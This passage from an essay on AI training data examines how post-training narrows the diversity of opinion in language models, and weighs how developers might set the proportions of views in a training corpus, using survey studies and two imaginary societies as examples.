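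Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, found a similar pattern in free text. They compared versions of Olmo 3 by sampling 16 answers to each prompt and measuring how much the answers differed in meaning. Both standard post-trained versions kept little more than a third of the pretrained model's variety. In the version built for reasoning, most of the loss came from training on example answers written by two other models. Variety partly recovered when the developers continued training from that point on examples from more sources. Versions trained only with reinforcement learning kept about 93% of the pretrained model's variety. The narrowing therefore depends on the data as well as the method, and a single source of examples may be as limiting in post-training as a single publisher is in a small corpus. However, these tests measured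 variety in meaning, not whether the answers took different sides.

Studies differ on whether models lean politically before post-training. According to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026), David Rozado found that assistants leaned left while their pretrained versions were fairly neutral. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* found that the pretrained Olmo 3 already leaned the same way as its post-trained versions, but less strongly. Pretrained models follow instructions poorly, so their apparent neutrality may partly be noise. Post-training can also shift different models in opposite directions. In *Whose Norms?* (2026), it made Llama more likely to put personal preferences ahead of cultural norms, and made DeepSeek and Mistral less likely to do so.

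### Training a model on the spread of opinion

Post-training models on survey answers is an obvious remedy, but it can make the narrowing worse. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, fine-tuned six models on individual World Values Survey answers from 14 countries. The models matched individual respondents better, by 1.7 to 11.9 points, but their answers for people from different countries became far more alike. On a diversity scale where real respondents score 37.9, the models scored between 17.5 and 31.2 before fine-tuning and all scored below 11 afterward. Ziaei found the same trade-off. Fine-tuning on survey answers produced the study's most accurate model, but it kept only 11% of the spread among Nigerians.

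A model that gives the most common answer for each kind of person will often be right, but it leaves out everyone who would answer differently. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, avoided this by training a small Llama model on the percentage of respondents who chose each answer in American opinion polls. On questions the model had not seen, the average distance between its answers and the public's fell from 0.22 to 0.13. So post-training need not narrow a model's answers if the training target is a distribution. However, a version that Jo trained on answers from a television quiz lost some of its ability to write creatively.

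Dierking and colleagues propose building such a target into reward training. The developer specifies how often each view should appear, and training penalises departures from those shares. At the best solution, each view's share is proportional to

*p*^(1−α) × *q*^α,

where *p* is its share under ordinary reward training, *q* is the developer's target, and α sets how strongly the target counts. If ordinary training leaves a view with 2%, the target is 50% and α is 0.5, the view ends up with 12.5%. Early experiments moved a model's answers towards their target while it continued to improve on a separate reward. But somebody still has to choose *q*, just as somebody has to choose the proportions of a corpus.

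### What should the proportions be?

Developers have at least four options: they could make a corpus mirror the text that exists, match the opinions of the population, or cover the range of defensible views, or they could document what it contains without aiming for any particular balance. Two imaginary societies show how these options differ. In Society A, 90% of adults want to ban a religious minority from building places of worship. In Society B, 40% of adults oppose the government, but because of censorship, only 1% of the published text about the government is critical.

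A developer who mirrors existing text doesn't have to choose between opinions. In Society A, mirroring would give the minority's case about a tenth of the text, or less if its members are poor or afraid to publish. In Society B, it would train the model on censored text. The Tilde team's argument about Russian law is a good objection to mirroring, whether or not their filter is a good one.

Matching the population works better for some uses than for others. A researcher forecasting a referendum in Society A needs a model that accounts for the 90%, but a model that answers yes nine times out of ten doesn't help a member of the minority who asks whether it is wrong to build a temple. One of Ziaei's survey questions shows the same conflict in real data. It asks how justifiable it is for a man to beat his wife, from 1 (never) to 10 (always), and the average answer in Kenya was 3.44. The fine-tuned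 Tulu model answered 1 for all 1,544 respondents, in every country, which is the right advice but a poor prediction of the survey.

A corpus can partly serve both purposes by describing a harmful majority view without arguing for it. The experiments with animal welfare texts in *Assert, don't describe* suggest that descriptions shift a model's own reasoning less than assertions do.

In Society B, the population's views are a much better target than the published text, but they are hard to measure and hard to match. Fear can distort survey answers too, and a survey may leave out questions about elections, as one did in mainland China. Even with a perfect survey, the developer would have to raise the share of critical text from 1% to 40%. With only the existing pages, that would mean showing the model each critical page 66 times as often as the others, and it would end up memorising what a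 few dissidents wrote. The Tilde team stopped at 2.5 repetitions.

Covering the range of defensible views is less demanding, because the text doesn't have to reflect the exact share of people who hold each one. In Society B, writing by exiles, older pages and text in other languages could supply some of the missing criticism, though exiles may not think like the people who stayed. In Society A, the minority's case is presented properly however few people support it.

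The difficulty is deciding which views count as defensible. Sorensen and colleagues' definition includes any view that a significant part of the population holds, including the majority's wish to forbid the temples. To exclude that view, the developer needs another standard, such as human rights law, and has to defend choosing it.

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron and colleagues reject the search for balance. They consider real political neutrality impossible, and say that giving every opinion an equal chance could mean including defences of Nazism. They want developers to document the composition of their data so that others can trace a model's behaviour to its source and decide whether to use the model. In Society A, a school or court could learn from this record that the model was trained on little text from the minority, but the model's answers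 would stay the same. In Society B, the record could show that 1% of the text was critical, but not what people would have written without censorship.

Documenting a corpus also doesn't remove the need to decide its proportions, because every training run uses some mix of text. The Tilde team had to choose how often to repeat Icelandic and whether to keep Russian pages about the war. Explaining those choices let other people dispute them but did not make them neutral.

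For pretraining, the strongest argument is for covering a wide range of views and documenting the resulting corpus. Dierking and colleagues' repair suggests that later training can bring back a view the model has learned but stopped expressing. Later training has much less to draw on if the corpus never included the view. Exact proportions matter more when a model is meant to represent a particular population, and a developer can set those later, using survey data for a named group.
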